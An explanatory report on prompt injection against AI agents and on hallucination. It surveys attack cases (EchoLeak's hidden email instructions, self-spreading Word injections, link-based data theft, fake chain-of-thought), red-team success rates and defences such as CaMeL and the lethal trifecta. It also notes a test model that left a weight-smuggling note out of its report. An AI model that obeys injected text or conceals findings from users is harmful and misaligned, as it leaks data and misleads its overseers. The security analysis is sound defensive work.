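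EchoLeak, an attack that the company Aim Security published in June 2025, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, the instructions could make it send confidential data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. The fix did not remove the underlying weakness, because Copilot still read outside text and instructions in one sequence.

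In July 2026, Willison reported on another attack on Copilot, in Word. Håkon Måløy had found that hidden instructions in a document could make Copilot alter the text a user was writing and copy the instructions into it, so that the new document could infect others. Microsoft had 144 days' notice before Måløy published, but still had no mitigation for the whole class of attacks.

Anthropic has also had to patch a single attack route. With one exception, its chatbot could open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which prevented an attacker from having it put private data into an address. The exception let it follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic removed the exception.

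### Why parameterised queries have no equivalent

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection because the database parses the command before it uses the visitor's text. The website first sends a command with a placeholder where, for instance, a customer's name belongs. The database parses it, which means it works out which words are commands and which are values, and settles what it will do, such as looking up one name in one column. It then uses the visitor's text only as a value, so nothing in the text can become a command. If a visitor types a command, the database searches for a customer with that name. Clever wording cannot defeat this defence because it doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

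A language model has no parsing step that finishes before the data arrive. The software puts markers around the system prompt, the user's messages and the results from tools, but the markers are also tokens, and the same parameters process them and the text they enclose. The markers affect the model only to the extent that training has made it respond to them. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found, according to Willison, that models seem to respond more to the style of a text than to the markers around it. When a user's message imitated the style of a model's private reasoning, the model could treat the message as its own reasoning and override its safety training.

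Even perfect markers would leave a problem that databases do not have. A database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret an email to summarise it, so the email must be able to influence the answer. Sometimes the user also wants the model to follow instructions in outside text, such as the installation steps on a web page. Whether a sentence on that page is data or a legitimate instruction then depends on what the user meant.

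In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is misleading if it makes developers expect an equally complete remedy. He prefers to think of a language model as a confusable deputy, a program that someone without authority can trick into using its authority. Since prompt injection may never go away entirely, he advises developers to make it less likely and limit the damage. OpenAI admitted the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

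The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), writing that prompt injection is known to be impossible to prevent in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader objected that the research behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems right. The argument based on models reading all text as a single sequence of tokens applies to today's models, but nobody has proved it for all possible models.

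### Training models to rank instructions

Because there is no hard boundary, developers train models to respect a soft one, often called an instruction hierarchy. The system prompt ranks above the user's messages, and both rank above text from tools, which the model should treat as information with no authority of its own. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one.

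The simplest way to train a model to ignore injected instructions is to record what it does on a task with no attack, add an injection to one of the tool results, and train it to take the same actions. Other methods compare a hijacked response with a correct one and make the correct one more likely, or reward the model for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Early versions used injections that people had written or built from templates. He et al. describe a shift towards automated attackers, because people cannot write enough varied attacks.

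According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI rewarded its automated attacker, a model called GPT-Red, for getting other models to violate higher-priority instructions, then used its attacks to improve GPT-5.6. One technique, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", succeeded in over 95% of attempts against GPT-5.1 but in less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Its name suggests that it exploits the same confusion about style that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell studied. GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office, and got it to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents.

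Training against prompt injection can have side effects. In simulated tests of early versions of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic twice saw the model leave out something it should have reported. In one case, it did not mention finding a fictional note that explained how to smuggle out a model's parameters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 attributes both omissions to this training. The model had learned to disregard suspicious tool results and apparently went on to conceal them from the user.

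A model that learns a ranking this way tends to follow it, but an attacker can try to overcome that tendency. Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks.

### What the 63% for Opus 4.5 measured

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of "prompt-injection style attacks". Willison (2025) transcribed the numbers in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. With a hundred attempts, the rate was 87.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 92.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

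These figures almost certainly cover more than indirect prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan tested the models on its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which uses attacks collected in a public contest. Anthropic reported results for indirect injection alone and for a combined test that added direct injection and jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.6, puts Opus 4.5 at 16.5% after a hundred attempts on the indirect attacks alone. Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors by then, but those corrections are unlikely to explain a drop from 63.0%. In the combined test, Anthropic also ranked Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 directly behind Opus 4.5, the same order as in the chart.

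The three numbers for Opus 4.5 also reveal how attacks accumulate. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% after 10 attempts, and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% after 100.

The reported 33.6% is a little below the first figure, but 63.0% is far below the second. Attempts are therefore correlated, as in CAISI's repeated tests, because attacks succeed far less often in some scenarios than in others.

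All three results would follow if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. A single attempt would then succeed 0.63 × 7.5% ≈ 4.7% of the time overall, and the chance of at least one success would be 34% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Real scenarios probably vary more gradually, and a new kind of attack might succeed in some where earlier attacks failed. But a persistent attacker may be almost certain to succeed in the weakest scenarios, and an attacker who can choose will look for those.

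### The decline in newer models

By mid-2026, Claude models were doing so well on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark that Anthropic stopped using it. Its replacement follows the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues and covers only indirect prompt injection. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked well across several models. The table gives Anthropic's results from July 2026 and the rate that independent attempts would produce.

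| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some. The most resistant model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% after 15 attempts. These results are not comparable with the 63.0% for Opus 4.5 because the attacks, scenarios and number of attempts differ.

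Anthropic also tested adaptive attacks with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. Both models used extended thinking, reasoning at length before they acted. Shade still broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once with Opus 5, compared with 23 with Opus 4.8. It had practised on earlier models, so an attacker that practised on Opus 5 might do better. In 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen, Shade practised directly on the test cases and broke seven with Opus 4.8 and one with Opus 5.

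Professional testers wrote attacks for 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser, and each scenario allowed ten attempts. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attack with extended thinking switched on.

| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
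| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode adds two programs around the model, one that checks incoming text for injected instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. These programs account for much of the zero result, since they also protected Mythos 5, and without them attacks on that model succeeded in more than half of the scenarios. Earlier safeguards were much less effective. In a 2025 browser test by Anthropic, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

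Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a small failure rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of real use, up to 2.3% of real scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. The sample is not random, so the uncertainty is larger.

### Whether the problem is nearly solved

The browser result led The Decoder to suggest that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, though it noted that the zero depends on auto mode. Two other tests also give reason for optimism. Willison describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his email assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6. All 6,000 attempts failed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs then made 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, across 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none succeeded.

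But an earlier zero that Anthropic reported did not last. In November 2025, Shade failed to break any computer-use scenario with Opus 4.5 in extended thinking, even with 200 attempts. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Three months later, Anthropic reported that the new attacker broke 78.6% of the scenarios with the same model. The later zeros come from different tests and may last longer, but they also show only that particular attackers failed.

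Results also depend heavily on who designs the test. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Luna was the most resistant in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, but by far the least resistant in the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used.

| Version of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's tests, average success rate | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
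| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The difference in the number of attempts may explain part of the reversal, but a customer looking for the safest version would still make opposite choices depending on which test they used. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 are similarly inconsistent. It scored 2.6% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, close to the best score, but without safeguards it was one of the weakest models in the browser.

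Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models, which choose what to publish. In February 2026, VentureBeat compared the reports on Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Only Anthropic had published attack success rates for each type of use and for repeated attempts. Google described its model as more resistant than earlier ones without giving absolute rates. Anthropic's greater openness makes its models' failures easier to find, but it changes benchmarks so often that progress over several years is hard to follow.

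Auto mode catches far more dangerous commands than asking the user does, but it still misses some. In Anthropic's comparison, it would have blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while human reviewers refused only 13.6%. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger presented an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that he said beat auto mode 80% of the time. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection. The model had run ordinary-looking code without noticing what else it would load, rather than obeying a hidden instruction. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the 720 failed injections, though it reached the same goal another way.

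Collecting ever more attacks and training models on them may also fail to eliminate prompt injection. In November 2026, He and colleagues compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small open model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of cases and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each attacker's successes, then tested both copies with three attacks that were not in the training data. The strongest of these hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks 47.5% of the time and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks 27.5% of the time.

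*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that PISmith supplied 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282, but the final rates represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, respectively. The gap of eight tasks could be partly luck, although the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The comparison suggests that the number of attacks is a poor measure of how much a model learns from them. It does not show that such training makes a model worse than leaving it alone, because both copies had been retrained.

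He and colleagues think the larger collection was less useful partly because it contained many rewordings of a few tricks. An automated attacker is rewarded whenever it succeeds, so once it finds a trick that works, the reward does little to encourage new ones. Both attackers had features meant to encourage variety, but these responded to differences in wording, which an attacker can produce without changing its strategy.

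The researchers' system, PIPETTE, breaks successful attacks down into recurring components and gives the attacker an extra reward for successes that the known components cannot explain. It then trains the agent to judge whether each step serves the user's task, instead of only rewarding or punishing the final outcome. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the retrained agents. Qwen3-4B also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after retraining, up from 61.86%. Attackers who could revise their injections over about 250 tries still broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

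Better training can therefore lower the rate much further, but a patient attacker still gets through. This counts as mitigation under the definition used for the other failure classes. Willison draws the same conclusion for developers. He was impressed that 6,000 attempts on the email assistant failed, but he would still not let an agent take any irreversible action that an injection could trigger.

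## Limiting the damage of an unfixed failure

A developer who cannot stop every injection can still limit what a hijacked agent can do. If an assistant cannot send anything outside a company, an attacker who takes full control of it still cannot steal the company's files. This containment does not rely on the model detecting attacks, so it works equally well whether the model resists half of them or nearly all.

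### The conditions for data theft

A prompt injection can steal data only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has some way to send information out, as Willison (2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. The third condition is easy to overlook. In the ChatGPT leak of 2023, for example, the data left through a request for an image.

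Willison lists 17 attacks of this type on commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors promptly dealt with almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. Vendors cannot do this for users who connect tools from several suppliers, because each tool may be harmless until someone combines it with the others. A single tool can also make an attack possible. One connector for GitHub, where programmers store and share code, could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and could publish proposed changes.

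Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, either through human approval or another reliable check. An email assistant could follow the rule by reading messages only from trusted senders, working in a test environment without sensitive data, or sending new messages only to trusted recipients. An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

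Willison's list covers data theft, while Meta's also covers sabotage. Suppose a programming agent reads public bug reports and can delete a company's database, but cannot send data outside the company. It therefore does not meet Willison's third condition. It has all three properties in Meta's rule, because deleting a database changes state, so someone would have to approve its actions.

Neither list guarantees safety. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, called both lists "helpful heuristics" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* and said researchers had already shown attacks that need only two of the properties. For instance, a hijacked agent without access to private data could still send spam.

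### One email task in CaMeL

Both lists treat an agent as a single unit that an attacker either controls or does not. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", splits the agent so that the part that chooses actions never reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

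1. A privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software without any AI, runs the program. It fetches the email and records where the text came from.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns Bob's address. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
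4. The interpreter marks the address as derived from the email. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these tags record both the source of each value and who may read it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. If it does not recognise the address, it asks the user to approve the message.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads that instruction, and it cannot forward anything. The program has no forwarding step either, and nobody can add one after the privileged model has written the program.

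A subtler injection could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The program would then run as planned and send the message to the wrong person. Willison's 2023 Dual LLM design, which CaMeL builds on, had this weakness. With CaMeL's tags and policy, the interpreter stops at the unknown address instead of sending the message. It also stops if Bob has started using a new address, because the policy cannot distinguish the two cases.

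### What the design guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted content cannot add actions to the plan, a property that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* They point out that such content can still influence which planned branch the program takes. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue, a false statement that it is overdue can trigger the payment unless a policy stops it.

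CaMeL's protection against wrong recipients and similar tricks depends on its policies, which people have to write and maintain. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without policies, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Schneier and Raghavan, whom Willison (2025) quotes, object that using separate models doubles the attack surface. An attacker can target the quarantined model, but CaMeL's design assumes that this model will sometimes obey an injection. The objection is stronger when several agents work together.

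Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. One agent read the database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. An injection in the database could not change the plan of the agent that read it, but it ended up in the summary. The coordinating agent included that summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the entire request as trusted and added a step that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

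Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. They tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the separate channels. These attacks did not adapt to the defences, so the zero success rate is weaker evidence of security than the design itself.

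### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 harmless tasks for testing whether a protected agent is still useful. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the original tests of the CaMeL defence found that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a later test in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

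In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, undefended agents completed 71.0% of the same tasks on average. The difference of about 41 points can't be attributed to CaMeL alone, because the two studies used different set-ups. The undefended results ranged from 22.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 88.7% for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues made a fairer comparison on another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, where they ran the same five models with and without CaMeL. With CaMeL, task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

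This drawback arises largely because the privileged model has to write the whole program before the agent reads any data. The form of each tool's results must be specified in advance, so developers have to document every tool. The approach also works poorly when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested CaMeL on seven agents and found that it completed no useful runs for the three that handled shopping, everyday errands and work on GitHub, because the privileged model could not turn their tasks into a complete plan.

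Newer designs may reduce the loss of capability. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents GAAP, which can plan in several rounds and, in its developers' own tests, performed about as well on AgentDojo as an undefended agent. Other researchers accept the loss. A group from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere proposed several containment designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, as Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

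The benefit of containment is also becoming harder to demonstrate. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent test without CaMeL, so for that model the test could measure CaMeL's drawbacks but not its benefit. A developer who saw only these results would have little reason to adopt it.

### Adoption by late 2026

Few products had adopted the full design. An article sponsored by the security company Sophos in SC Media, published after April 2026, found neither CaMeL nor the Dual LLM design in any mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Sophos has a commercial interest in other defences, but the products' makers also had not announced adopting either design in the accounts of their safeguards discussed here.

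Developers who built their own agents had more options. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that its Agent Framework now included FIDES, which labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The labels carry over from one tool to the next, as in CaMeL.

Google borrowed part of the idea for its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that checks each action the agent proposes and can veto it. This model sees only a description of the action, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task and asks the user to confirm purchases and messages. But Chrome does not offer CaMeL's guarantee, because the main planning model still reads untrusted pages and the checking model can misjudge an action.

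OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced a blunter method, an optional setting for business customers. The company began extending it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no request can carry data to an attacker's site. It also switches off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. OpenAI said most users did not need it.

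OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says the setting does not guarantee that data cannot leak, because data may still escape through apps that remain enabled. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the setting because it does not depend on a model's judgment, but concluded that ChatGPT's default settings must lack robust protection against data theft.

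### Who approves the exceptions

CaMeL, Chrome and Meta's rule all rely on a person to approve some actions. The CaMeL paper acknowledges the risk of user fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving everything. This may have happened when Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 1,053 paid testers each encountered one such command during a programming session. They refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. They caught only six that auto mode had missed, so using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, a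 design that sends every difficult case to a tired user offers much less protection than it appears to.

Having auto mode review commands instead of the user improves these numbers but makes containment depend on a model's judgment again. The model missed 116 dangerous commands, and an attacker can look for more like them. Lockdown Mode avoids this by blocking some actions with no option to approve them, although users of personal accounts can still turn it off for a single chat from a menu.

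### Failures without a boundary

If conventional software can recognise and block the action that causes a particular harm, containment can be as good as a fix against that harm. An agent with no route to the outside cannot leak data, whatever instructions an attacker gives it. But many harms do not involve an action that a rule could forbid.

CaMeL would not stop the hotel's penguin joke. The user asks for a summary, the quarantined model writes one that ends with the joke, and the interpreter shows it to the user, who is allowed to read it. An attacker could insert a false payment deadline the same way. OpenAI warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer in Lockdown Mode.

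Sometimes the user tells the agent to obey untrusted text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes two trials of CaMeL without policies in which the privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, so the attacker regained control. CaMeL's developers had excluded a case of this type from their threat model. Three other systems that track information flow also left such cases unsolved, which suggests that the whole approach is limited in this way. Software can record that an instruction came from a file but cannot determine whether the user would have wanted the agent to follow it.

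Failures without an attacker can be just as hard to contain. Meta states that its rule does not protect against hallucinations or an agent's own mistakes. Suppose a model examines a chest scan, misses a tumour and reports that the patient is healthy. Restricting which files the model can open or where it can send data would not help, because the harm occurs when a doctor relies on the report. A hospital could have a radiologist read every scan independently, but the model would then save little work. If the radiologist only approved the model's reports, the hospital would depend on the kind of review that Anthropic's testers did poorly.

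## Hallucination and the proofs that it is unavoidable

Containment does little against hallucination, so developers can only make the model err less often or get it to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the information. The mathematical proofs about hallucination do not rule out a model that declines to answer, although some researchers and journalists have concluded from them that language models will always hallucinate.

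### What counts as a hallucination

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A hallucination has to be a plausible falsehood, so a misspelt word is an error but not a hallucination. Other cases are harder to classify. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) notes that many people count arithmetic mistakes as reasoning errors. The 2025 paper, however, treats miscounting the letters in a word as a hallucination. An answer marked wrong in a test may also be correct, because the answer key may lack a valid alternative, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

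The three birthdays are an example of confabulation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as arbitrary answers that can change when someone repeats the question. A model that has learned a popular misconception may instead give the same wrong answer every time.

Lying usually means saying something the speaker believes is false. A model that has never seen Kalai's birthday has no true date to conceal. But Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected hallucinations from a model's internal values or from its answers to further questions. A confident guess can therefore misrepresent how uncertain the model is, even if it hides no fact. Some researchers use "lie" more broadly for any statement that contradicts the model's training data.

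Hallucination is older than chatbots. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues studied image captions that mentioned objects missing from the picture, and in 2020 Maynez and colleagues found that summarising programs added facts that were not in the article. It is therefore reasonable to say that hallucination in neural text generation was documented by 2018, and there may be earlier reports.

### Facts that appear only once

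Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns base models, which are trained only to predict text, and assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability on average.

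The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. For n training documents with at most one fact each, the hallucination rate is then, with 99% probability, at least

(share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

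Facts seen once matter because they reveal how many facts the model has not seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Take all the statements of birthdays in the training data and set one aside at random. The rest still contain that birthday unless it appeared only once. If 20% of the statements are one-offs, there is therefore about a 20% chance that the next question, drawn from the same source, concerns a birthday that the model has never seen. A model that always answers has to guess, and its guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. Even if it makes no mistakes about the birthdays it has seen, its error rate is

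0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%

Birthdays don't actually fit the 2023 formula. With only 364 wrong dates for each right one, its third term is 300/364 ≈ 0.82, which is more than the 0.20 it has to be subtracted from, so the formula guarantees nothing. The 2025 paper closed this gap and extended the theorem to questions and to training data that contain "I don't know". For birthdays, its bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

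where s is the share of one-offs, N the number of training examples and δ the miscalibration. For a calibrated model with s = 0.20, this guarantees an error rate of at least 18% with 100 million examples, but only 8% with one million. The paper also proves that a calibrated model need not do noticeably worse than 20%.

The theorem does not apply to facts that the training data repeat, such as capital cities, or to facts that follow a rule, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for models to invent references to publications, since most publications appear in many places. Their bound therefore does not explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. They suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

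### Producing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues derived their 2025 results from a comparison of two tasks. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements and random plausible falsehoods, and a judge has to say which are valid. Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns every statement a probability. It accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods. The theorem then says that

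error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the mix misjudged) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is the miscalibration at this cut-off.

The proof links each kind of mistake by the judge to false statements in the model's output. If the judge accepts 10% of the falsehoods, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/E, so it produces falsehoods more than 10% of the time. If the judge rejects 10% of the true statements, a calibrated model must put about 10% of its output below the cut-off. At most V/E of that output can be true, since there are only V true statements and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest must be false. A judge that makes both mistakes at these rates misjudges 10% of the mix, while the model's error rate is at least about 20%, which explains the factor of 2.

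This comparison helps predict which errors will disappear as models improve. Correct spelling follows easily recognised patterns, so the bound is close to zero. Errors in letter counting depend on the type of model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and found one. Changing the type of model does not help with a birthday that is missing from the data.

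The assumption that δ is small holds for base models because training keeps it small. If a model gave too much probability to all the statements above the cut-off, scaling that probability down would reduce its loss. Later training can increase δ. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theorem therefore does not set a minimum error rate for finished chatbots.

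### The argument from computability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli make no assumption about calibration. They represent the truth as a function f that gives one correct answer to every possible question, and count any other output as a hallucination.

Their proof starts with a list of models, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and a list of all questions, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines f, the function that gives the correct answers, so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. Georg Cantor used the same method, called diagonalisation, to prove that no list can contain all the real numbers. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, each model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The result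 holds for any list of models that a computer program could generate, and such a list can include all current language models at every stage of their training.

But the "truth" in this proof is a function built to contradict the models. The proof shows that no model can match every conceivable f, which does not mean that a model must be wrong about birthdays, medicine or anything else that people ask about. A model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still be wrong on only a tiny share of the questions it gets in actual use. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position in its title. Xu and colleagues' definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives another answer, so the theorem does not distinguish an honest refusal from an invented date.

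*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the result as a reason to rely on outside help, such as search and human checks. That may be good advice, but the theorem offers little support for searching a fixed database, because a model combined with one is still a computable function and the same proof applies to it.

### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it looks up questions in a fixed list, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Their bound does not apply to this program because it is not calibrated. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn readers not to conclude from their theorem that hallucination is inevitable.

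In the birthday example, a model that declined exactly the 20% of questions it had no information about would make no errors and still answer the other 80%. Real models cannot identify those questions perfectly, so they guess at some they should decline and decline some they would have got right. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem for base models, because the 2025 theorem holds even when the text includes such examples.

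### How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess is 30% likely to be right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none. If a wrong answer instead lost L points, guessing would earn 0.3 − 0.7L on average.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for the guess | Score for "I don't know" | Answering pays if confidence is above |
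|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the researchers argue that this scoring causes hallucination to persist.

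OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, had slightly higher accuracy, answering 24% of the questions correctly to GPT-5-thinking-mini's 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined only 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4, both below the 0 a model would get by declining every question.

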